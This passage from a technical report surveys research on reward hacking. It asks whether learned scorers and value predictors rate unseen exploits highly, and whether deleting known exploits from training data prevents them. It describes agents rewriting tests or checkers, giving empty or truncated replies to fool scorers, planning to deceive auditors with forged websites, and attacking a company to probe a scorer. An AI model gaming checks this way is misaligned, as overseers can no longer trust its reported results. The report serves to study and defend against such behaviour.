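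Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. If $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the step scores and $w$ is the step with the lowest one, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

Safe opening steps now earn nothing extra, because one bad step sets the credit for everything before it. With this rule the agent reached an average of 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% it reached when rewarded for correct final answers. But reward hacking eventually began in every run that relied on the scorer alone, at step 270 in one reported run. The agent began answering with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, and the scorer gave these replies high scores.

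Cheng and colleagues trace this to the scorer processing text from left to right. It scores each step using only what came before, so it has no information that the reply is about to end. The step labels mark errors, and a polite phrase at the start of a solution is not an error.

Cheng and colleagues found another failure that is closer to an unseen exploit. In a run that combined the scorer with checks of the final answer, some replies became extremely long and repetitive but still passed the answer check. These replies first appeared at step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365. The scorer did not penalize the repetition. They attribute this to the absence of such repetition from the scorer's training data.

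A controlled comparison shows that the labels affect which hack appears. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) built two scorers from the same language model and the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from the human step labels, and the other, without labels, from the probabilities the language model itself assigned to marks of "correct" and "incorrect" after each step. Both then served as rewards in the min-form method.

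Agents trained against the scorer with human labels collapsed into empty or nearly empty replies on all three Qwen models, in one case within 50 steps. The unlabelled scorer led to no visible hacking on the two models that specialize in mathematics. The general-purpose model began to hack it at around step 100, writing one sensible opening step, such as splitting an absolute-value equation into its two cases, and then stopping. The examples that Gadetsky and colleagues print have scores between 0.94 and 0.99.

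To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third scorer with the ordinary supervised method, but on labels that the unlabelled scorer had produced. The empty replies did not come back. Instead, the agent put a whole solution into one long step, again exploiting the length of the reply. The researchers conclude that the kind of hack depends mainly on the pattern of the labels and much less on the training procedure. They tested this on only one agent model, so it may not hold for others.

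The two papers differ on whether a little ground truth helps. Cheng and colleagues checked the final answers on a tenth of the problems and added the results to the reward. Training then stayed stable, and average accuracy rose to 53.3%. Gadetsky and colleagues tried the same mixture, but it did not reliably delay the hacking. In one comparison, the hacking came earlier with the checked answers. They suggest that a different weighting or a larger share of checked problems might change this.

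These step-label results don't show what an agent would do against a value predictor, because a value predictor forecasts success rather than checking for errors. An empty reply should get a low forecast if some recorded attempts ended without an answer. An agent that writes a sensible first step and then stops is more worrying. A value predictor scores an unfinished attempt by how such attempts usually turned out when the agent carried on, so a good first step should get a high forecast. If no recorded attempt stops at that point, the data doesn't teach the predictor to lower the score for an agent that does, and that agent would get the high forecast without doing the rest of the work.

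## Tests on exploits kept out of the training data

The direct way to test how a value predictor scores an unseen exploit is to train it on data without the exploit, then have it score attempts that use it. Nobody appears to have published this test for a coding agent's value predictor. The nearest experiments use video games, simulated robots and short texts, and their results are mixed.

### How to run the test

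The experimenter picks a kind of exploit, such as making the test program quit early, and collects attempts in an environment where that exploit is impossible. This excludes the exploit more reliably than searching finished transcripts for it, because a search can miss some cases. The experimenter trains the predictor on these attempts and then freezes it. For each of a set of new tasks, the predictor scores an honest success, an honest failure and an attempt with the exploit. Comparing attempts at the same task matters because the scores may otherwise reflect how hard the tasks are. A value predictor scores every turn, but the most important score is at the turn where the agent commits the exploit, because that is when a foresight reward would reward it.

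Let $Q_s$, $Q_f$ and $Q_e$ be the average scores for the successes, the failures and the exploits. The position of the exploit between the other two is

$$p = \frac{Q_e - Q_f}{Q_s - Q_f}.$$

The predictor rates the exploit like an honest failure when $p$ is 0 and like an honest success when $p$ is 1. In the invented four-feature example, the exploit scored 0.80, an ordinary good fix 0.92 and a failure 0.03, so $p$ is 0.87.

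An experiment needs both comparisons, because an exploit that scores below honest fixes can still take over on tasks the agent can't solve.

A second predictor, trained on the same data plus correctly labeled exploits, makes the result easier to interpret. If the second predictor also scores the exploit highly, its input probably lacks the information needed to tell the exploit from good work, and the missing examples are not the main problem.

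### The critic in CoinRun

The clearest result on an actual value predictor comes from the game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. They used an actor-critic method, in which the actor chooses the moves and the critic estimates future reward from the screen. Training uses that estimate to improve the actor. The critic is therefore a value predictor fitted to realized outcomes, though it scores the situation rather than the action. The agent earned 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so every label was correct.

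Langosco and colleagues then gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. A screen with the end wall but no coin, and so no reward left, was rated as highly as one where the agent was about to win. If the earlier parts of the level are used as the low comparison, $p$ is close to 1. They also computed which pixels most affected the critic's estimate, and the wall's pixels affected it at least as much as the coin's.

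Standing at a wall without a coin earns no reward, so it is not an exploit of the game. A predictor close to the recorded-reward function $f_R$ would give it 0. The high score is purely a forecasting error, caused by a feature that correlates with the outcome. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such correlates can produce high scores, but it is no evidence about predictors that have learned how a checker works. Standing at the wall would become an exploit if a developer used the critic's estimate as a foresight reward.

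When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The agent therefore wasn't maximizing the critic's estimate. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to rate the wall highly, so one can't tell what a predictor rates highly by watching the agent trained with it.

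*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a CoinRun agent can ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. It suggests that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all, which may explain why the coin mattered so little. A scorer that doesn't represent the coin can't lower an attempt's score for the coin's absence. A language model pretrained on code can probably do better, since it can represent the difference between a repaired function and a rewritten test before anyone trains it to predict success.

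*CoinRun* (2023) also shows why the test should include honest failures. An agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because coins often lie on the way. The first figure is therefore weak evidence that the agent was after the coin. Likewise, a score of 0.6 for an exploit means little without the scores of honest failures for comparison.

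### Tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four text datasets close to the design above. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements, such as test results, and a true answer that the measurements are meant to reveal. The trusted part of each dataset contains only examples where the measurements are right. The untrusted part also contains "fake positives", where every measurement is yes but the true answer is no. In this report's terms, the measurements are the recorded reward, the true answer is the intended outcome, and a fake positive is a successful exploit.

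In one dataset, each example is a short Python program in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault that starts with a diamond in it. Three print statements then report the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and its contents. In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond but a rock of equal hardness remains, and the protector has already overwritten the code that reports the shine and the contents. All three printouts are the same as if the diamond were still there.

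The table describes the four datasets. The last column shows how well a model trained on both parts could predict whether all the measurements would be positive, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | What the trusted part contains | Trusted examples | Prediction of measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Programs built from 29 simple templates | 5,000 | 0.93 |
| Stories about an AI told to make a profit | Simply written stories from a smaller set of prompts | about 420 | 0.91 |
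| Rules for rewriting a text | A subset of the possible rules | about 1,330 | 0.75 |
| Function correctness | Functions of at most four lines | about 11,400 | 0.80 |

One simple baseline was to train a model only on the trusted part of the data, which contains no tampering, so that exploits are held out. The model learns to predict success from this data and then scores real and fake positives. Roger and colleagues measure the probability that a random real positive scores higher than a random fake one.

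An accurate copy of the intended-outcome function $f_I$ would get 1 on this measure. An accurate copy of $f_R$ would get 0.5, because it scores all of these examples 1 and every comparison is a tie. A result clearly below 0.5 means the model tends to score the fakes higher, which neither function does.

Some methods rated fake stories above real ones. In these stories, an AI describes its plan for reaching a profit target, and in a fake positive it plans to deceive the auditor, for instance with a forged bank website. The simple baselines either failed to separate real from fake stories or somewhat favored the fakes. Probes (small classifiers on top of a frozen model) fitted to the trusted stories also scored significantly below 0.5. Roger and colleagues attribute this to some feature that distinguishes real from fake but runs against the natural generalization from the trusted stories. The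 probes weren't a strict held-out test, because the frozen model beneath them had also learned to predict measurements on the untrusted stories.

The other datasets are less informative. Four elaborate techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamonds dataset. On function correctness, the dataset closest to real coding, the simple baselines did better. But every technique did poorly there, mainly because the models could barely predict the test results.

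All of the more elaborate techniques use the untrusted part of the data, which includes tampering but not the true answers. The one that works best on the stories picks out examples where the measurements disagree, on the theory that a disagreement often comes from a failed attempt at tampering. It needs data that contains such attempts, so it doesn't help against an exploit that no agent has tried.

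These models read a finished text and predict its measurements without running anything, so they are more like execution-free verifiers than value predictors. Roger and colleagues evaluate them only on examples where every measurement is positive. Their measure can therefore show that a predictor ranks exploits below good work, but a predictor that scores 0.9 on it could still rank exploits above every honest failure.

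### Value functions that start from clean data

The most favourable evidence comes from *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026). Its method, MCVL, first trains an agent on data without exploits, then uses what the agent learned to decide which later experiences it should learn from.

The agent keeps a store of past steps, each with its recorded reward, and trains on samples from it. When a new step comes in, MCVL makes two copies of the agent, trains one on the store alone and the other on the store plus the new step, and predicts how well each copy would do. It adds the step to the store only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well. The score of a simulated run of $n$ steps is

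$$\hat{G}_n = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t R_\psi(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n,a_n),$$

where $R_\psi$ is a reward model fitted to the recorded rewards and $Q_\theta$ is the agent's own value function, which estimates everything after step $n$.

In the game Box Moving, the agent should move a box upwards. In the full version, a cell at the bottom gives a reward of 5 each time the agent presses it, and the agent gets the most reward by pressing it repeatedly while the box moves down. The agent first trains in a version without that reward, so its reward model learns that moving the box down is bad. When the agent first receives the 5, the copy of the agent that learns from this step heads for the cell. The reward model still doesn't predict the 5, so it scores that copy below the one that moves the box up, and MCVL discards the step.

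Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four gridworlds and on three robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator, with ten runs each. Ordinary agents learned the exploits, but in all seven tasks MCVL agents ended with about the same true performance as agents trained on the true reward.

They also removed the filter to test the reward model alone. They froze the model after the first phase and trained the agent on its predictions instead of the recorded reward. This version is very close to the held-out design, because the only safeguard against the exploit is a model that was never trained on it.

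| Task | Exploit missing from the first data | Agent trained on the frozen reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Press a cell that pays 5 while the box moves down | Matched the true-reward agent |
| Absent Supervisor | Cross a penalty cell while no supervisor is present | True performance collapsed |
| Tomato Watering | Use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered | Recorded reward rose and true performance fell |
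| Rocks and Diamonds | Flip a switch that changes the reward for rocks from −1 to 10 | Matched the true-reward agent |
| Reacher (robot arm) | Hold the arm in one small region for 15 steps, which pays 50 | Matched the true-reward agent |
| Ant (walking robot) | Hit the ground hard at speed, which inflates a sensor reading | Matched on average, but one run collapsed |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | Lower the front tip at speed, which inflates a sensor reading | Matched the true-reward agent |

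The frozen model was good enough in five of the seven tasks, which Opryshko and colleagues call perhaps surprising. The comparison in Tomato Watering is unfair because the filter used a simulation unaffected by the bucket, and the agent without the filter had no access to it.

Absent Supervisor is a clearer failure. In the first phase, the supervisor was always present and entering the penalty cell always reduced the reward, so the reward model should have learned to penalize this. But in nine of ten runs without the filter, the agent did worse than the worst agent trained on the true reward. Its recorded reward was also low, so the frozen model had simply become inaccurate, probably because a screen without a supervisor looked unlike anything in its training data. Another experiment supports this explanation. When Opryshko and colleagues drew ten supervisors on the screen instead of one,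 a purely visual change, the predicted rewards became significantly wrong and MCVL detected the exploit less consistently.

In the failed Ant run, the agent found errors in the frozen model and drove the predicted return far above what it could achieve, while its true performance collapsed. The same thing happened in Choudhury's text game, where predicted reward kept rising as success fell.

### What MCVL assumes

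MCVL needs an initial dataset that contains no exploits. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues built a safe version of each game without the exploit, and for the robots they used random movements, which rarely trigger the exploits. In Box Moving, 300 training steps in the safe version were enough for every run to avoid the exploit. Without any such training, MCVL behaved like the ordinary agent.

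The more demanding assumption is that the learned score already ranks exploits below honest behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues prove that MCVL rejects any step that lowers the true return by more than

$$2\left(\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R + \gamma^n \epsilon_Q\right),$$

where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_Q$ are the largest errors of the reward model and the value function on any situation and action, measured against the true reward. With their gridworld settings, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $n = 30$, this comes to about $31.4\,\epsilon_R + 0.43\,\epsilon_Q$. Rewards there lie between −1 and 1, so an agent can lose at most 40. If the reward model overrates a single action by 0.8, the proof covers only losses above 25. The proof therefore takes for granted the thing the held-out test is supposed to find out, namely how wrong the model is about behaviour it has never seen.

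Opryshko and colleagues point out that the bound is conservative, because the same model scores both copies of the agent and many of its scoring errors cancel. But the error from overrating an exploit wouldn't cancel, since only one copy has learned to use the exploit.

In the four-feature coding example, suppose the agent meets a bug it can't fix and finds the exploit by chance. MCVL compares a copy that has learned the exploit, which the predictor scores at 0.80, with a copy that fails honestly, which scores 0.03, so it keeps the exploit. If the agent could reliably fix the bug, the honest copy would score 0.92 and MCVL would discard the exploit. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that if the first data already taught the reward model to value the wrong thing, MCVL won't reject behaviour that exploits it. Their example is a boat-racing game where an agent circles to collect boosts instead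 of finishing the race.

In another experiment, they compared the agent before and after each single training step instead of training two copies for longer. This didn't reliably prevent exploits, because the agent's behaviour changed only after its value function had learned to rate the exploit above the alternatives, and by then the model doing the checking rated it higher too.

### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

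In Heath's best run with learned approval, the agent never blocked the camera, so MONA appears to have passed a held-out test. An ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of attempts in the original paper's released results.

But one of the two classifiers behind the approval had learned from labelled exploits, so the exploit was in the training data as a negative example. Even if a fully trained agent never blocked the camera, we would learn nothing about how a predictor scores an exploit it hasn't seen.

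Heath's other runs don't show whether learned approval works, even for a known exploit. He tried budgets of 768 to 3,072 training steps, two horizons and two dataset sizes, mostly with one run per setting. Strong exploitation did not return in any learned-approval setting, but the main failure was that agents didn't learn the task. He suggests the classifiers may have been too noisy for agents to learn either the exploit or the intended behaviour.

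The same code could run the proper test with little extra work. One would drop the other classifier and train only the one for intended behaviour, using attempts in which the agent never blocks the camera. Before training any agent, one could then compare the classifier's score for blocking the camera with its scores for pushing one box in and for wandering about. The board has only 16 squares, so one person could inspect many of the scores by hand.

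### A scorer that keeps learning

A developer can also refit the scorer while the agent trains, so that new exploits enter the scorer's training data soon after the agent finds them. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) does this with a scorer that learns to tell demonstrations from the agent's own answers, and rewards answers that resemble the demonstrations. In its test on Countdown-Code, where a model solves arithmetic puzzles and can tamper with its own evaluation, tampering rose briefly around training step 30 and then fell to nearly zero. The paper's hypothesis is that once tampering became common, the scorer learned that it was typical of the agent and gave it lower rewards.

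About 10% of the demonstrations contained tampering, so the exploit was not held out here either. The scorer also learned from demonstrations rather than outcomes. The brief rise is still suggestive, because a frozen scorer would have had nothing to correct it during that period. Refitting to recorded outcomes might not correct the scorer in the same way, since a tampered evaluation is recorded as a success.

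### Why the scores come out high or low

The CoinRun critic and MCVL's reward models both learned from correct labels on data without the exploit. The critic gave the unseen case the highest score, but the reward models mostly did not. The most likely reason is that the wall had been present at every success in CoinRun, while the exploits in Box Moving and in Rocks and Diamonds consisted of things the initial data had already labelled as bad (a box moving down, a rock in the goal), and only the extra reward was new.

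The extra reward didn't raise the scores because MCVL's networks were small and had no information from outside the game, so they couldn't predict that a switch would make rocks valuable. If a predictor built on a language model draws on information about test scripts, its forecast will include the extra reward from the start, and the MCVL result won't apply to it.

Coding exploits are more like the wall than the box, because they can end the same way most successes do. A predictor would learn to score them low only if its training data included honest failures that also end with a clean log and a confident report, and agents do produce some of these failures.

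The number of such cases needed seems to vary a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents pursued the coin much more often when 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the goal was always placed in a region around one corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept heading for the corner until that region was quite large. These results are all about agents' behaviour, and nobody has repeated them with the critic.

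*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explains why including rare cases in training may not be enough to correct an agent's goal. An agent that pursues the wrong goal in those cases loses little reward on average, so ordinary training barely changes it. Similarly, a predictor's errors on rare cases add little to its average loss, so training barely corrects them.

When the training data can't separate two features, the model's inductive biases determine which one it learns, and these are hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned colour over shape, though nothing in training favoured either. They expect models to learn whichever feature is simpler or gives more frequent feedback. Roger and colleagues similarly expect training on trusted data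 to work when the true answer is easier to compute than the measurements. In a coding transcript, it is much easier to tell whether the log is clean than whether the patch is correct, so this condition isn't met, which suggests that the predictor would rate exploits that leave a clean log highly.

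## Why deleting known exploits from the data is not enough

To stop a predictor from learning to value exploits, developers can search the recorded attempts, delete the exploits they find and train the predictor on the rest. The case against relying on this has four premises:

1. Detectors miss some exploits, which stay in the data as recorded successes.
2. Honest successes have many of the same surface features as exploits, so those features still go with success after deletion.
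3. Deletion removes the examples that could teach the predictor that exploits are bad work.
4. Agents find exploits that nobody had listed.

Even a perfect detector would solve only the first of these problems.

### Detectors miss some exploits

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested how well general-purpose models find exploits in coding sessions. Their benchmark, TRACE, has 517 trajectories, of which 249 are benign and 268 contain at least one of 54 types of exploit, ranging from rewriting tests to flooding the code with comments. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories, and three software engineers reviewed them and rejected about a fifth.

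The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one trajectory at a time and 63% when it could compare several. These are not shares of exploits caught. They are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 score for exploits and the F1 score for benign trajectories. For either class,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of trajectories the judge puts in the class that belong there, and the recall $R$ is the share of the class that the judge finds. With TRACE's proportions, a coin flip would score about 50% and a judge that never flagged anything about 33%. A score of 45% therefore suggests a judge that rarely flags anything. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved this way as a judge: every trajectory it flagged did contain an exploit, but it missed most of the others.

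Judges were much better at detecting exploits that involve the tests than exploits that depend on context, such as abusing a tool. They often excused an exploit because the user in the conversation had accepted the result, or because the agent had openly described its shortcut. If a developer deletes what such a judge flags, the exploits left in the data are probably those that look most like good work.

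A developer today could do better than these scores suggest. The trajectories are synthetic, stronger models have come out since January 2026, and a developer can train a dedicated detector instead of prompting a general-purpose model. But such a detector learns from known exploits and may not recognize others.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured how well such a detector transfers. They trained a language model, the hacker, to earn high scores from a frozen reward model. They then trained a small classifier, the auditor, to tell the hacker's exploits from good answers using the reward model's internal activations. They measured the probability that the auditor rates a random good answer above a random exploit, which is 0.5 for guessing.

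An auditor that had learned from coding exploits scored 0.84 on coding exploits, while auditors that had learned from flattery or needlessly long answers scored 0.58 and 0.55 on them. Auditors carried over much better between flattery and length (0.75 to 0.77), so performance seems to depend on how different the new exploits are from the ones the auditor learned from.

A weak detector still has some use. Beigi and colleagues used the flattery auditor to cut the reward for suspicious answers while they trained a coding agent. The agent's exploit rate was 48.2%, compared with 61.3% without an auditor and 19.6% with the coding auditor.

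### Honest successes have the same features

In the invented four-feature example, the predictor learned from 500 honest successes and 500 honest failures and rated an unseen exploit 0.80. Suppose the agents also produced 50 exploits, each with a test edit, a clean log, a confident claim and no visible patch, and the script recorded them all as successes.

The shares behind the four factors now change. For example, 350 of 550 successes edit a test file, where before it was 300 of 500. The odds of success also start at 550 to 500, or 1.1. The exploit's odds become

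$$1.1 \times 3.18 \times 3.03 \times 1.82 \times 0.341 \approx 6.57,$$

which gives a score of 0.87.

If the developer finds and deletes all 50 exploits, the data are the original 1,000 attempts again and the score returns to 0.80. If the developer finds only 30, the score is 0.83. The quality of the detector hardly matters in this example because most of the exploit's score comes from the honest successes.

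The developer could go further and delete every attempt that shares the exploit's four features, but this would also remove about 49 honest successes and 12 honest failures. The exploit would still score 0.70, because test edits, clean logs and confident claims would remain common among the successes with a visible patch.

These numbers are for a model that adds up evidence feature by feature. After ordinary deletion, a model that looked up the pass rate for each combination of features would also give the exploit 0.80, because 49 of the 61 honest attempts with the same features as the exploit succeeded.

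### Deletion removes the counterexamples

The developer has to find an exploit before deleting it. Once found, it could stay in the data with a corrected label, as a failure. For the same 50 exploits, the odds are then

$$0.909 \times 2.2 \times 2.475 \times 1.65 \times 0.244 \approx 2.0,$$

and the score is 0.67. The table compares the three choices for the additive model and for a model that can learn a separate pass rate for each combination of features.

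| What happens to the 50 exploits | Additive model | Model that combines features |
|---|---|---|
| They stay in the data as successes | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| The developer deletes them | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| They stay in the data as failures | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The additive model learns little from the corrected labels because it has only one factor per feature. It can lower the exploits' scores only by slightly lowering the factors for test edits, clean logs and confident claims, which affects every attempt with those features. The honest successes limit how far these factors fall, and the factor for a clean log drops only from 3 to about 2.5. The combining model can lower its score for this combination of features without changing how it treats a clean log elsewhere. In its data, 49 of the 111 attempts with this combination are successes, so it gives the exploit a score of 0.44.

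The 49 honest successes stop the score from falling further. To separate them from the exploits, the model needs another feature, such as whether the agent weakened a test. Suppose the network can represent this feature, which is true of all 50 exploits and none of the other 61 attempts. If the exploits are in the data as failures, using the feature reduces the model's total cross-entropy loss on the 111 attempts from about 76 to about 30. If the developer has deleted the exploits, the feature is false for all 61 remaining attempts, and using it doesn't reduce the loss.

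Correcting the labels doesn't fully solve the problem either. On a bug the agent can't fix, the predictor still rates an exploit higher (0.44) than an honest failure (0.03).

The predictor may also learn to recognize only the exploits in its data. Beigi and colleagues retrained their reward model on the hacker's exploits and then trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, against it. The agent exploited coding tasks in 32.3% of cases, down from 56.9% with the original reward model but still well above the 3.8% before reinforcement learning.

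There is some evidence that penalties for known exploits also reduce other kinds. In *Countdown-Code*, the researchers reduced the reward whenever an agent passed the tests by tampering with the files. Larger penalties also made the agent less likely to use a different exploit, hard-coding answers to the visible tests, on two standard coding benchmarks. Its exploit rate fell from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other. This result is about an agent's behaviour, though, and the penalty may have worked by keeping the agent from practising exploits, which wouldn't carry over to a predictor.

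### Honest answers that came from thinking about exploits

Deletion removes attempts based on what the agent finally did, so the remaining attempts can still contain traces of exploits the agent considered. In 2025, researchers tested whether such traces matter for agents. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one visible test case was wrong, so a solution could pass every test only by treating that case specially. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that required special treatment of the wrong case, and the model exploited the tests in 28% of its answers.

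The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, chose honest ones and removed any remaining exploits, leaving 146 honest solutions. They then fine-tuned the model on these solutions without the prompt that had encouraged exploits. On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model exploited the tests significantly more often than the original model. When they left the prompt in the training data, the exploit rate fell.

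The model's written reasoning seems to be part of the explanation. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning in the training set, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted in 20% that one was wrong. The researchers conclude that training reinforced this reasoning along with the honest answers.

Readers disputed the filtering in online discussions of the experiment, and one argued that the language model that classified the solutions could have missed exploits. The researchers replied that they had checked many of the solutions by hand and removed two or three exploits that the classifier missed. They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the experiment, which needed no classifier because each option was known to be honest or not.

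Another reader suggested that the filter introduced a bias by removing problems where exploiting comes naturally and leaving problems where the model talked about exploiting but had no good way to do it. Sampling ten answers per problem weakens this explanation, because even a problem that often leads to exploits usually yields at least one honest answer. Several readers proposed training on the answers without the reasoning, and the researchers agreed that this would be informative.

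The effect also depended on how often a model exploited the tests before training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already exploited them often, did so less after training on the same data, though still more than when they were trained with the original prompt. The researchers don't think this mechanism explains why deployed models exploit tests today.

Nobody has run the experiment with a value predictor. If the cleaned data contained many successes in which the agent had considered special-casing a test, a predictor that reads the agent's reasoning would have a similar problem, because it could learn that such reasoning goes with success.

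### Agents find exploits that nobody listed

Developers can delete only the exploits that some agent has tried and someone has recognized. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, apparently to find out how the scorer worked. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) cites this incident as a reason to doubt that developers can fix every loophole in advance.

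Agents also find unlisted exploits in much simpler settings. *Countdown-Code* trained eight models with reinforcement learning and no demonstrations of cheating, and two of them learned to cheat. One, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, changed the puzzle's target number to match a sum it could work out. A larger Qwen model, which had seen demonstrations from a model that sometimes cheated, almost always rewrote the checking function instead. A developer who knew only about the rewritten checker would have had no reason to look for changed targets.

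Even if deletion makes exploits rarer at the start of training, it may not delay exploitation. Deng and colleagues tested something close to this in 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes. They defined the onset of exploitation as the first training step at which at least half of the agent's attempts are exploits. Agents that exploited more often before training didn't always reach onset sooner, and some that rarely exploited at first learned to do so quickly. With the same starting agent, onset also changed with the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate. These agents were optimizing a recorded reward, not a predictor's score.

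The developer could instead keep finding new exploits, adding them to the training data and retraining. Researchers have tested this approach most thoroughly on programs that play Go.

### Go programs and their blind spots

Go is a two-player board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, uses a neural network whose policy head proposes moves and whose value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. The value head learns to predict who wins the games KataGo plays against itself, so it is a value predictor trained on outcomes. The rules determine who won, so the recorded reward exactly matches the intended outcome.

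*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes opponents, called adversaries, trained to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. An adversary could query KataGo's network but could not see its weights, and it won or lost under the normal rules. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the same adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

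Repeating the training against the patched program produced a different attack. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. It won 95.7% of its games against the patched program and 97.3% against the unpatched one. In the games against the patched program, KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. Human amateurs can easily beat this adversary, so it wins only because of a specific weakness in KataGo.

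For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The value head had learned from exact results, but it gave almost the highest possible score to positions that were already lost.

Searching further ahead only partly made up for the error. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of its games. An agent trained one step at a time on a value predictor's scores has no such search to correct them.

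### Training on known attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. KataGo played these games to the end, so its value head learned the true result of each one. This is like keeping known exploits in the data with correct labels, which is a stronger measure than deleting them.

The defence worked against the existing adversary, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 that examined 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against networks with this defence, it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different ring.

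*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own continued training on attack positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat the program and training the program to beat the adversary. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how new or retrained adversaries performed against each defence.

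| Defended program | Attack | Positions examined per move | Games the attack won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | New kind of ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on more attack positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
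| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from outside the series | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This lets the adversary revive a dead group of stones. The network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, so the information needed to avoid the mistake was available to the value head.

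In the nine-round defence, each new version of the program quickly learned to beat the latest adversary in over 95% of games when searching 256 positions per move. But it still lost to attacks that used rings of a different size or with a different group of stones inside. Tseng and colleagues say these differences are subtle to a human player and don't make the attack much harder to defend against. The program seems to have learned to recognize particular rings rather than to understand why a ring-shaped group is in danger.

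Training also made the program harder to attack. The adversary from outside the series won 4% of its games when the defended program examined 4,096 positions per move, and the gift attack became weaker with more search. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program completely. In their nine-round defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the program to resist them. Developers of coding predictors may have the same problem, since they have to find an exploit before they can label it.

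The adversaries in Go were trying to win games, and KataGo's wrong estimates helped them because KataGo relied on those estimates. In the coding case, an agent with a foresight reward is rewarded with the predictor's score itself. The ring attack came from KataGo's opponents, not from the agent using the value head, but it shows that a value predictor can rate unfamiliar positions very wrongly even after an enormous amount of training on exact results.

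### What deletion does achieve

Deletion can work well on the data that agents learn to imitate. In *Countdown-Code*, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,599 demonstrations from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the tests, about 1.2% of them by cheating. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, and by the end it cheated in about 96% of its attempts. When they removed every cheating demonstration before the fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero throughout the reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried. A strict instruction not to tamper with the tests also stopped the cheating, but it reduced honest success to zero.

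Partial deletion probably helps too. When 5% of the 2,000 demonstrations showed cheating, models began to cheat later than when 10% or 20% did. Two of the three models tested also cheated less in the end.

The researchers could delete every cheating demonstration because they could check the arithmetic exactly. Few coding projects have such an exact check, though a developer would have to run it only once, on a fixed set of attempts. The experiment also used one simple environment with a few ways to cheat, and it measured an agent's behavior rather than a predictor's scores.

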